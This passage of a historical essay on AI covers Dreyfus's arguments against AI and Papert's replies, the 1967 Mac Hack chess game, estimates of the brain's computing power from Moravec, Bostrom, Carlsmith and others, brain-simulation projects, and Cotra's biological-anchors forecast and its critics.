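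Papert also complained that Dreyfus imagined computers searching every list from top to bottom. Nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order. A program that keeps halving the range needs about 20 comparisons to find a name among a million, so a large store of facts is not always slow to search. But this method works only if the program knows what to look up, and nothing tells the bettor to look up goldenrod. Papert's reply refutes the claim of impossibility but does not solve the practical problem of finding what is relevant.

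Before a program can solve a problem that nobody has stated precisely, something has to decide which facts matter and which operations make real progress. People made these decisions for the logic program. If researchers instead write a planning program to make them, that program must also tell essential operations from inessential ones, so it needs a further program to plan its own work, and that program needs another. This regress of planning programs ends only if a programmer supplies the distinction at some level.

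Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because their goals come from needs, which can be vague. Someone may feel only that something is wrong, and find out what he needed when some action makes the feeling go away. A programmer cannot specify such a goal in advance, because it becomes definite only as the person solves the problem.

This argument shows that a program must start with something it did not work out for itself, but the same is true of people, who don't choose their basic needs. If an unreasoned feeling of unease can end the regress in a person, Dreyfus needed to explain why a built-in measure of success could not end it in a machine that learns by trial and error. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Dreyfus praised, already included a learning program. Dreyfus had a stronger case when he said that nobody knew how to build such a program for the loosely defined problems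 of ordinary life.

The circularity of context arises because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend partly on it. People can leave every word a little vague and settle only what they need to. Dreyfus argued that a computer needs an exact meaning for each word, and so "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate".

Dreyfus thought the same problem arose in chess when programmers tried to define "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether an exchange allows a forced checkmate. But whether there is a forced checkmate depends on which pieces are in danger. If the programmer cuts the definition short, the machine plays crudely, but if he tries to include everything, the program loops and cannot play at all.

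Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Dreyfus's reasoning implied that nobody could solve them, since x depends on y and y depends on x. Adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define a thing in terms of itself. The factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of 0 is 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program works down to 0 and then multiplies back up to get 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The calculation ends even though the definition is circular in form. A chess program could define danger in the same way, or calculate it only as precisely as time allowed.

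Papert also gave an example from vision, Adolfo Guzman's program for dividing a line drawing of overlapping blocks into separate objects. It used clues such as the T-shaped junctions where one edge runs into another. A single junction does not show which of the three regions around it belong to the same object, but the program combined many ambiguous clues into one interpretation of the scene.

Papert was right that mutual dependence does not make a problem unsolvable, but his equations specify the relations between x and y, and nobody had written down how the meanings of words in a story depend on each other. He accepted that ambiguity in speech, images and text was a serious practical problem but rejected Dreyfus's explanation of it.

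### The four areas and the role of hardware

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and expected digital computers to succeed in only two of them. He concluded that intelligence was not a single scale along which machines were steadily advancing.

| Area | His examples | His verdict on digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | Memorising nonsense syllables; looking up words in a mechanical dictionary | They can do it |
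| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles; translating ordinary language; recognising varied or distorted patterns | They cannot do it at all |
| Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Nim, tic-tac-toe and checkers; proofs in decidable mathematics; reading typed pages | They can do it, and AI's only unqualified successes are here |
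| Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess and go; proofs in undecidable mathematics | They can do it only to a small extent |

Dreyfus used the division to explain why success at logic puzzles had not led to success at translation, and to answer researchers who counted each new program as a step towards human intelligence. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards reaching the moon.

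Dreyfus's boundary between simple and complex formal activities was weak. He classed checkers as simple partly because a program could explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert pointed out that this was absurd if it meant a full search. A typical position has about seven legal moves, so there are 7^20, or roughly 80,000 trillion, sequences of 20 moves. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need about 2,500 years. Checkers programs therefore examined only some of the possibilities, as chess programs did, and chess differed mainly in having more moves to choose from. How much of a game a computer can search depends on its speed and on how well it prunes, so this boundary was bound to shift as machines and programs improved. The boundary around non-formal activity does not depend on speed in the same way.

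Dreyfus took two positions on hardware that are hard to reconcile. When discussing methods, he wrote that "only experimentation" could show how far "newer and faster machines", better programming languages and clever heuristics would advance the field, and added that the recent slowdown suggested the limit might be near. When discussing information, he claimed that a limit existed in principle. If he was right, experiments with faster machines can only show how much progress is possible before that limit.

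His practical advice followed from the second position. In the short run, people and digital computers should work together. For example, a chess player could zero in on an interesting part of the board and have a machine count out the possibilities there. In the long run, researchers would need non-digital machines that shared the three human abilities, so in a sense Dreyfus did blame the hardware, though for its type rather than its speed. He cited Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer.

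Papert thought this ignored the obvious question of size. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were too much for the computers of the day, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

Papert proposed four kinds of barrier that might stand between researchers and an intelligent robot:

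- Turing barriers, which are things no finite machine can do;
- theory barriers, which come from what researchers do not yet know;
- economic barriers, such as the cost of a hundred person-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits;
- people barriers, meaning a shortage of talented people with the right knowledge.

Dreyfus saw a Turing barrier, but Papert thought the economic and people barriers mattered most. Papert believed that intelligence came from a large amount of knowledge and definable operations on it, so he did not expect one programmer with a share of an IBM 7094 (a large computer of the early 1960s) to get very far. On this view, AI needed larger computers and much more programming, but not a fundamentally different kind of machine.

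Papert reasonably objected to drawing sweeping conclusions from tiny programs, but his own explanation has held up less well. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, a trivial amount by later standards, and the Cyc project wrote down knowledge for decades without producing general intelligence. Papert had shown only that Dreyfus could not rule out barriers other than missing theory, not that missing theory was a minor barrier.

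### Simulating the brain

In 1965, Dreyfus himself raised a simple objection to any claim that digital computers cannot be intelligent. The brain is a physical object, and physical processes obey laws that people can write as equations. A digital computer can solve equations if it has enough time and memory, so it could simulate a brain, along with whatever intelligence the brain has. Dreyfus accepted the principle behind this objection.

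One of his three points in answer was that simulating a process in steps does not show that the process itself works in steps. He imagined a device that processed information through chemical solutions settling into balance. A computer could calculate the result by solving many small equations, but the chemicals would settle without solving any.

He also argued that the simulation would process different information from the person. If the person were looking at a face, the computer would be working on voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain rather than on information about the face. He concluded that the simulation would explain the brain's physiology but not be a psychological theory of how people think.

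Both points count against Newell and Simon, who claimed that their programs worked roughly as people think. They don't count against someone who only wants a machine that gets the same results, because neither shows that the computer's behaviour would be less intelligent. Dreyfus recognised this and made a third, practical point, that nobody knew the equations for the brain and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long.

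In effect, Dreyfus answered the simulation objection by saying that scientists knew too little about the brain and that computers were too slow. Either could change, so this is a much weaker claim than saying that simulation is impossible in principle. His answer also leaves open whether a simulation would need every chemical detail or only a simpler description of what the cells do.

Dreyfus was also too confident about what such machines would do with sensory information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the figure point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal". Papert replied that some existing programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one. To find a line, a program has to examine the space around it, and what it finds there can distort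 its measurements. Papert did not claim that the human illusion had the same cause, but his example showed that a program can follow exact steps and still misperceive a figure.

### The Mac Hack game

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and lost. Papert says he arranged the game. The game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* shows that Dreyfus played white and that the game lasted 37 moves. In an oral history quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt recalled that Dreyfus was not a strong player but thought he was fairly good. According to Chessprogramming wiki, Simon described the game as "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning two weak players.

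A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with a single comment, Dreyfus's own remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction, and the text of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* supports him. Later accounts have often overstated his claim. In 1965 he had reported only that one program lost to one child, but Wall (2008), in *MacHack Attack*, writes that Dreyfus asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, and CASTAC, an anthropology blog, attributes a similar belief to him.

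But Dreyfus had also put chess among the complex formal activities and written that "significant developments" there would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as significant. If it did, Dreyfus was wrong about chess, and his way of finding the limits of computers was unreliable. If only a world champion would count, a limit could be "near" and still lie beyond most people's ability, and researchers were not deluding themselves by hoping for ordinary human competence.

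Mac Hack was not yet a good player. It scored half a point from five games at a Massachusetts tournament in January 1967, according to a report reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2017). The report put its provisional rating at 1239 and described it as a beginner whose play was "extremely erratic". Still, its win over Dreyfus was some evidence that chess programs had not stopped improving.

Mac Hack's method is also relevant to Dreyfus's argument about fringe consciousness. Like other programs of its kind, it first picked out plausible moves and then searched their consequences. Papert cautiously compared these two stages to zeroing in and counting out. Mac Hack did the first stage by definite rules, well enough to beat Dreyfus, who had said that people do it in some other way. This doesn't settle how people do it, but it shows that a program can get useful results without the human ability.

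To explain Mac Hack's strength, Papert stressed that Greenblatt had good software for editing and debugging, and had designed the program so that people could easily understand and change it. He did not mainly credit a faster machine or a new theory of chess. Some of what Dreyfus took for a limit on computers was probably just unfinished programming.

### *What Computers Can't Do* and two readings of the claim

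Dreyfus expanded his argument in a book. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, thanks Papert among the readers without whose help it would have been easier to read "but also easier to dismiss". He now explained the persistent optimism of AI researchers by four assumptions, which Brey defines as follows:

- The biological assumption is that the brain carries out a symbol-processing program, as a computer's circuits do.
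- The psychological assumption is that human thinking consists of manipulating symbols by formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that people can express all knowledge in formal rules that do not depend on context, even if nobody uses such rules in thinking.
- The ontological assumption is that the world, so far as people can know it, consists of definite facts that are independent of each other.

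Dreyfus began questioning the biological assumption in 1965. He quoted newer research showing that a nerve cell, once thought to be a simple on-off switch, adds up incoming signals in a graded way before it fires. He found the evidence from psychology about the psychological assumption weak but not conclusive either way.

The epistemological assumption mattered most, because AI could succeed without the first two. A computer can use a formula to predict a planet's position, even though the planet doesn't use one to move. Similarly, if people could state all their knowledge in formal rules, a computer could behave intelligently without thinking as people do.

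Dreyfus objected that rules need further rules for applying them. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot", which can mean "at a high temperature" or "spicy". A programmer might add a rule that it means "spicy" in a text about peppery food. But someone can also burn their tongue on a spicy dish that has just come out of the oven, so the new rule needs exceptions, and the exceptions need rules of their own. People can stop adding rules at some point because they already understand the situation. Dreyfus argued that this understanding comes from having a body, needs and practical skills, and does not consist of further rules. He rejected the ontological assumption for a related reason. He held that people first experience a meaningful situation and pick out separate facts from it only later, if they have to.

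It is unclear from this how much Dreyfus thought he had ruled out. He may have meant that no digital computer can have general human intelligence, whatever program it runs, or only that no program can have it by storing explicit facts and applying rules that people have written.

Dreyfus's own statements favour the broad reading. In a 1967 paper that Papert quotes, he wrote that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". In his preface to the 1972 book, Oettinger quotes Dreyfus as seeing no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like a human being's. Dreyfus said the philosophically interesting question was whether they could do it with a digital computer.

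But his arguments mostly support the narrow reading. He assumes that relevant facts, goals and meanings must each enter the machine as separate, definite items. A digital computer needs definite symbols, but a symbol need not stand for a fact. A photograph might enter as a million exact numbers, each giving the brightness of one point and none meaning "nose" or "Cézanne". A program could calculate a judgement about the picture from these numbers without anyone having listed the features that matter. Papert made a similar point about algebra, where x is a definite symbol even though its value is unknown.

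Dreyfus did consider programs that learn. In 1965 he discussed a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated its own tests for recognising letters, and he agreed with Bar-Hillel that a computer could translate well only if it learned about the world. But he argued that learning a language already requires the three human abilities, so learning could not be a way around them. The broad reading depends on this claim, which he defended mainly by describing how children learn from people whose activities and interests they share. That description does not show that a machine could not learn in another way, just as Wang's program had proved its theorems in another way.

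The two readings also differ on how much faster hardware would help. If the broad one is right, a faster digital computer would only reach the same limit sooner. If only the narrow one is right, faster machines would do little for programs built from hand-written facts and rules, but could help a great deal by making another kind of program practical.

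## The case that computers were too slow: estimates of the brain's computing power

Papert had complained that Dreyfus overlooked the possibility that the programs of the 1960s just needed much larger computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then a graduate student at Stanford, tried to calculate how much larger. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he estimated that the human brain was about a million times as powerful as a typical computer in an AI laboratory, and called this gap a reason for the field's disappointing progress. He revised the figure over the next two decades, and other researchers produced their own. These estimates became the main quantitative argument that slow hardware had held back AI.

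### Moravec's million-fold gap

Moravec noted that octopuses, crows and people all solve problems cleverly, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a simple creature with a primitive net of nerves. He inferred that intelligence does not depend on one rare trick, and that engineers could reproduce it once they had enough computing power. He compared this to the history of flight, which was "heartbreakingly difficult" with weak engines. With enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly", and engineers could best refine aerodynamics once they had mediocre aeroplanes to study.

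He thought AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems. Because their machines were too slow to run them, they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, which might not exist. A faster machine would let them compare many crude methods by experiment and improve the ones that worked. If so, faster machines would also have led researchers to some of the missing ideas.

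Moravec estimated the gap in two ways. One compared a computer with the human visual system:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as edge detection, to a whole image. The visual system therefore carries out about 1,000 operations on each image, or 10,000 a second.
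3. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed about 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million points.
4. Matching the visual system would therefore take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reduced this to 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

The other way was to count how many bits of information each system could generate as it changed state. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. A PDP-10 could generate at most about 10 million. This comparison is much weaker because it measures how unpredictably a system changes, so 40 billion switches flickering at random would score as high as a brain.

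Moravec expected the gap to close quickly. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought mass-produced microprocessors would speed the decline to a thousandfold in ten years. At that rate, a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 1986.

He ended by attacking influential colleagues who, he said, treated AI like theoretical physics and expected the rest to be easy once they had found the laws of intelligence. He saw AI as an engineering problem of scale and complexity that researchers could solve through small improvements and occasional insights. John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory, did not accept that computing power was the main obstacle.

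### The retina estimate

Moravec (1998) gave the best-known version of his estimate of the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He based it on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects where brightness changes across an image or over time, and the brain uses this to find edges and movement.

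1. The retina's output cells make about a million of these detections for each image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

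The last step is the most doubtful. Moravec scaled up by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would lower the estimate to a million MIPS, or 10^12 instructions a second. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does as much useful work, per unit of volume or per neuron, as the retina, which is specialised for detecting edges.

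Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and said the result supported the estimate. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power to win, a third might have seemed plausible too.

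Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain also rose over the years. His 1976 essay put it at a million PDP-10s, or about 10^12 instructions a second. His book *Mind Children* (1988) raised it to 10^13, and his 1998 paper raised it to 10^14. Computers improved faster than the estimate rose, but his predicted date of 1986 was still much too early.

In 1998 he forecast that cheap machines with 100 million MIPS would arrive in the 2020s, and that home computers would have this power before 2030. He was right, as far as instructions can be compared with FLOP. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) lists Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games that does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and cost $1,599.

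### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI researchers did not get the faster computers developed between 1960 and 1990. By his account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold in that period, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. If he was right, the failure to reach human-level AI by 1990 does not show that computers were already fast enough.

He blamed money. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, traces the price of the machines that AI researchers used:

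| Period | Typical price | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | Generous defence funding after the Soviet satellite Sputnik |
| 1970s | $1 million | Military funding fell after the Vietnam War |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | Funding recovered a little, but many more groups shared it |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | Researchers got workstations of their own |

Each fall in the price of the computers researchers used cancelled out the gain in computing power per dollar. Moravec thought researchers accepted this mostly out of necessity, but partly because they still believed the early machines should have been powerful enough.

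From 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and many applications improved. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

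Computer chess was the main exception to the thirty-year stall. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily from 1956 to 1997. Moravec attributed the improvement to "a handful of good ideas" and mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines of play a machine could explore.

This evidence shows that faster machines made particular applications possible. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from speed alone, because methods and training data improved over the same years. For example, Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Moravec praised, learned statistical patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. The Cyc project had much faster machines after 1990, but they did not give it common sense.

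By Moravec's own numbers, the stall can explain only part of the slow progress. With the whole 100,000-fold improvement, researchers would have had about 10^11 instructions a second in 1990, still a thousand times short of his estimate for the brain. More funding might have brought reading machines and speech recognition forward by some years, but on his figures no budget could have bought human-level hardware in that period.

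In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher later at Oxford, argued that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s and 1980s because the hardware was too weak, and that the cause of its past failure would soon be gone. The first claim follows if his estimate of the required hardware is right, but the second holds only if hardware was the sole cause. Bostrom himself thought researchers still had to discover how the brain learns and how it is organised at birth, which he guessed would take until about 2012.

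### How the answer depends on the method

Any estimate of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s depends on what is counted, because brains don't do arithmetic on real numbers. Moravec counted the instructions a program needs to get the same result as a piece of the brain. Others counted signals between neurons. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections (synapses) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be far lower, because groups of neurons often fire together to make one signal stand out from the noise.

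The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 1999, with 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* (2007), in a passage the Foresight Institute republished in 2009, gives Kurzweil's figure as about 10^16 and contrasts it with the view of Marvin Minsky, who kept insisting that existing machines were adequate. Hall took this to mean a good personal computer of the time, at about 10^11. On that reading, the two estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, and Minsky in effect believed that better ideas could replace nearly all the hardware Kurzweil thought necessary.

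Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined what it would take to copy a particular brain in software. The computing power needed depends on how much biological detail the copy must include. If it can model groups of neurons instead of individual ones, updating 10^13 connections 100 times a second takes about 10^15 FLOP/s. Modelling each neuron's signals raises this to about 10^18. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of each neuron takes about 10^22, adding the cell's chemistry takes about 10^25, and following single molecules takes about 10^43. According to AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects such estimates, participants in the workshop behind the report thought the levels of detail requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s were the most plausible.

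These higher figures estimate the computing power needed to copy a brain, and a machine could need far less to be as intelligent. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes much more computing than adding two numbers. Similarly, if some details of a cell's chemistry affect thinking only by changing when the cell fires, a program that gets the firing right can leave them out, but nobody knew which details those were.

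Joe Carlsmith investigated how much computing power would match the brain's for Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts. He compared four approaches: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from parts that computers can already imitate, using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and comparing how fast brains and computers move information. He gave most weight to the first, which suggested that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21. He stressed that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus. The estimates also assume enough memory and fast enough connections, which a real computer may lack.

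AI Impacts estimated how many signals per second pass along the brain's connections, then converted this to computing power by assuming that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as computers. This gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether the assumption holds.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and puts the range in the literature at 10^15 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18, but it multiplies by the maximum rate at which a neuron can fire. Neurons don't all fire at that rate continuously, so this estimate is closer to a theoretical peak than to what the brain does.

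| Estimate or machine | What it counts or measures | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as Hall interprets him | A good personal computer of 2007 | 10^11 |
| Moravec, 1976 | A million PDP-10s | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly the brain's mechanisms | 10^15 (plausible range 10^13 to 10^17) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
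| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026 | Signals between neurons | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Signals between neurons | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals between neurons, in bits | 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrical detail within neurons | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Cell chemistry | 10^25 |
| *Machines for comparison* | | |
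| IBM Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Fastest supercomputer of its day | 2.6 × 10^14 |
| IBM Roadrunner, 2008 | First petaflop supercomputer, about $100 million | 10^15 |
| Nvidia B200, in wide use in 2026 | One AI chip | 2 × 10^15 |
| Fugaku, 2020 | Japanese supercomputer, about $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 |

The AI chip's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic used to rate supercomputers. Allowing for that difference, one chip is now roughly as fast as Roadrunner was in 2008.

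Forecasters could tolerate such wide disagreement because computers were improving exponentially. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that needing ten times as much computing power would delay an emulation by only about five years. At that rate, moving from Moravec's 10^14 to Bostrom's 10^17 adds about 15 years, and moving from 10^14 to 10^25 adds about 55.

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were accurate. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and Fugaku had passed the higher one by 2020. But when he updated his paper in 2005, he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Hardware at the low end of the estimates was evidently not enough to produce general AI with the methods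 of 2005.

### Brain simulations of the late 2000s

A group of researchers hoped to use the new supercomputers to simulate brain tissue directly. If that had worked, scientists could have produced intelligence by copying the brain, without first understanding how intelligence works.

In 2005 Henry Markram of the Swiss university EPFL launched the Blue Brain project with IBM. It aimed to accurately model one neocortical column, a small cylinder of the brain's outer layer with about 10,000 neurons, within two to three years. Its computer could do 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 100,000 times the supercomputer record at the time. That assumes about a million columns, or 10 billion neurons. With the 100 billion neurons he had assumed in 1998, the figure would be ten times higher.

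Other simulations had more neurons and less detail. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a model of 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses that ran on a Blue Gene machine at IBM and took 99 minutes to simulate one second. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. His computers could not store that many connections, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them.

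In November 2009 a team at IBM under Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, and ran hundreds of times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Markram wrote an angry open letter to IBM calling the claim a "hoax". He objected that the simulated neurons were points, without the branches and ion channels that shape a real neuron's signals. He also argued that matching a cat's neuron count did not make the model anything like a cat's brain.

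Markram was right that the comparison with a cat was misleading, since the simulation did nothing that a cat does. But more detailed neurons alone would not have fixed this. A brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, and nobody had that information for a cat. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the simulations of the time used no scanned data. Their makers set the differences between neurons at random and chose the network's size to fit the computer. A machine a thousand times faster would have run the cat-scale model in real time, but the model still wouldn't have behaved like a cat.

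Small animals are a better test because hardware was already sufficient for them. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that modest clusters of computers could simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, but that scientists still knew little about how those brains are wired. For these animals, the obstacle was clearly missing knowledge. For simulating human brains, they expected computing power to be one of the most likely obstacles, along with money for scanning, but only if the rest of the research succeeded.

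The Blue Brain project produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than its founders had expected. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, the roadmap's estimate of the computing power needed to simulate individual neurons, but nobody had emulated a human brain. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that is probably still a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which makes the field's slow progress harder to interpret.

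### Running a mind and training one

Almost all these estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a mind and leave out what it takes to produce one. Someone with a computer that performs 10^14 operations a second would still need a suitable program to run on it.

If the program has to learn as a person does, Moravec's figures can be used to estimate how much computing the learning would take. At 10^14 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. A computer just fast enough to run the mind would need thirty years to train it, and researchers would have to start again if the result was disappointing. A computer a thousand times faster could finish in 11 days, so researchers could try dozens of designs in a year.

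Existing learning programs show the same difference. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A computer just fast enough to classify one image a second would have needed about 32 years to train it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, went through about 5 million games, far more than any person could play.

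Moravec had seen part of this problem. He expected learning to replace hand-written programs as computers became more powerful. He suggested that factories would train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors, then copy the results into every robot. But he based his forecast on when the robot's processor would be cheap, and did not estimate when the training would be affordable.

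Hardware may still have been a serious constraint after supercomputers passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005. A group that had Blue Gene/L to itself would have needed more than ten years to perform 10^23 operations, so the fact that no human-level AI followed is weaker evidence against the hardware explanation than it seemed. But if supporters of that explanation can raise the required amount whenever computers reach it, no result could ever count against them. They need to say in advance how much compute training would take.

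### Biological anchors and their critics

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to do that in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level AI, since a system could have that effect without matching people at everything.

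She started from Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and guessed that an AI system would need about ten times as much to run. She then considered several quantities from biology that might indicate the cost of training. Three sorts of anchor did most of the work:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP. (It is ten times the figure above because it starts from 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^14.)
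- The evolution anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in the history that led to human brains, about 10^41 FLOP.
- The neural network anchors lie between these. They assume a network about as large as the brain and use measurements of existing networks to estimate how many examples it would need.

The neural network anchors depend heavily on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Suppose a network that uses 10^16 FLOP/s needs 10^14 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^30 FLOP. If each lasts about three hours, as it might for a program learning to carry out small projects, training takes about 10^34 FLOP.

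Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected falling computing prices, rising spending on computing, and better algorithms that would need less compute to reach a given level of performance. She estimated a roughly 50% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by around 2050.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because a newborn's brain already contains whatever evolution built into it, and the learning programs she knew of needed far more examples than a child does. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, supports her caution. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that also relies on Carlsmith's brain estimate, cites a figure of about 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4. This is ten times the lifetime anchor, but GPT-4 could not do everything a person can. The evolution anchor is 10^17 times the lifetime anchor, so biology alone leaves a very wide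 range of estimates. Most of the precision in Cotra's forecast came from her assumptions about neural networks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and engineered machines use resources so differently that the amount a brain uses is very weak evidence of the amount a machine needs. He also argued that the compute required for AI falls as researchers learn more, so a forecast based on today's methods misses the discoveries that would make those methods obsolete. He thought AI would probably arrive well before Cotra's median date, by a route her calculation did not include.

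Yudkowsky also cited Moravec as an early example of the same mistake, saying that Moravec had used brain estimates to predict human-level AI for 2010. Other researchers replied that this misread *Mind Children*. Moravec had written that a humanlike computer would be available as a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and as a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by the late 2030s. The other researchers had the better reading, though Moravec's earlier forecast of 1986 for a million-dollar machine would have supported Yudkowsky's point well.

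In reply to the main argument, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, said he used Cotra's report to set rough bounds on the date and did not expect it to identify the year. He regarded her estimates more as a soft upper limit on how long AI would take, because it would come sooner if researchers found a much better method than the ones she considered.

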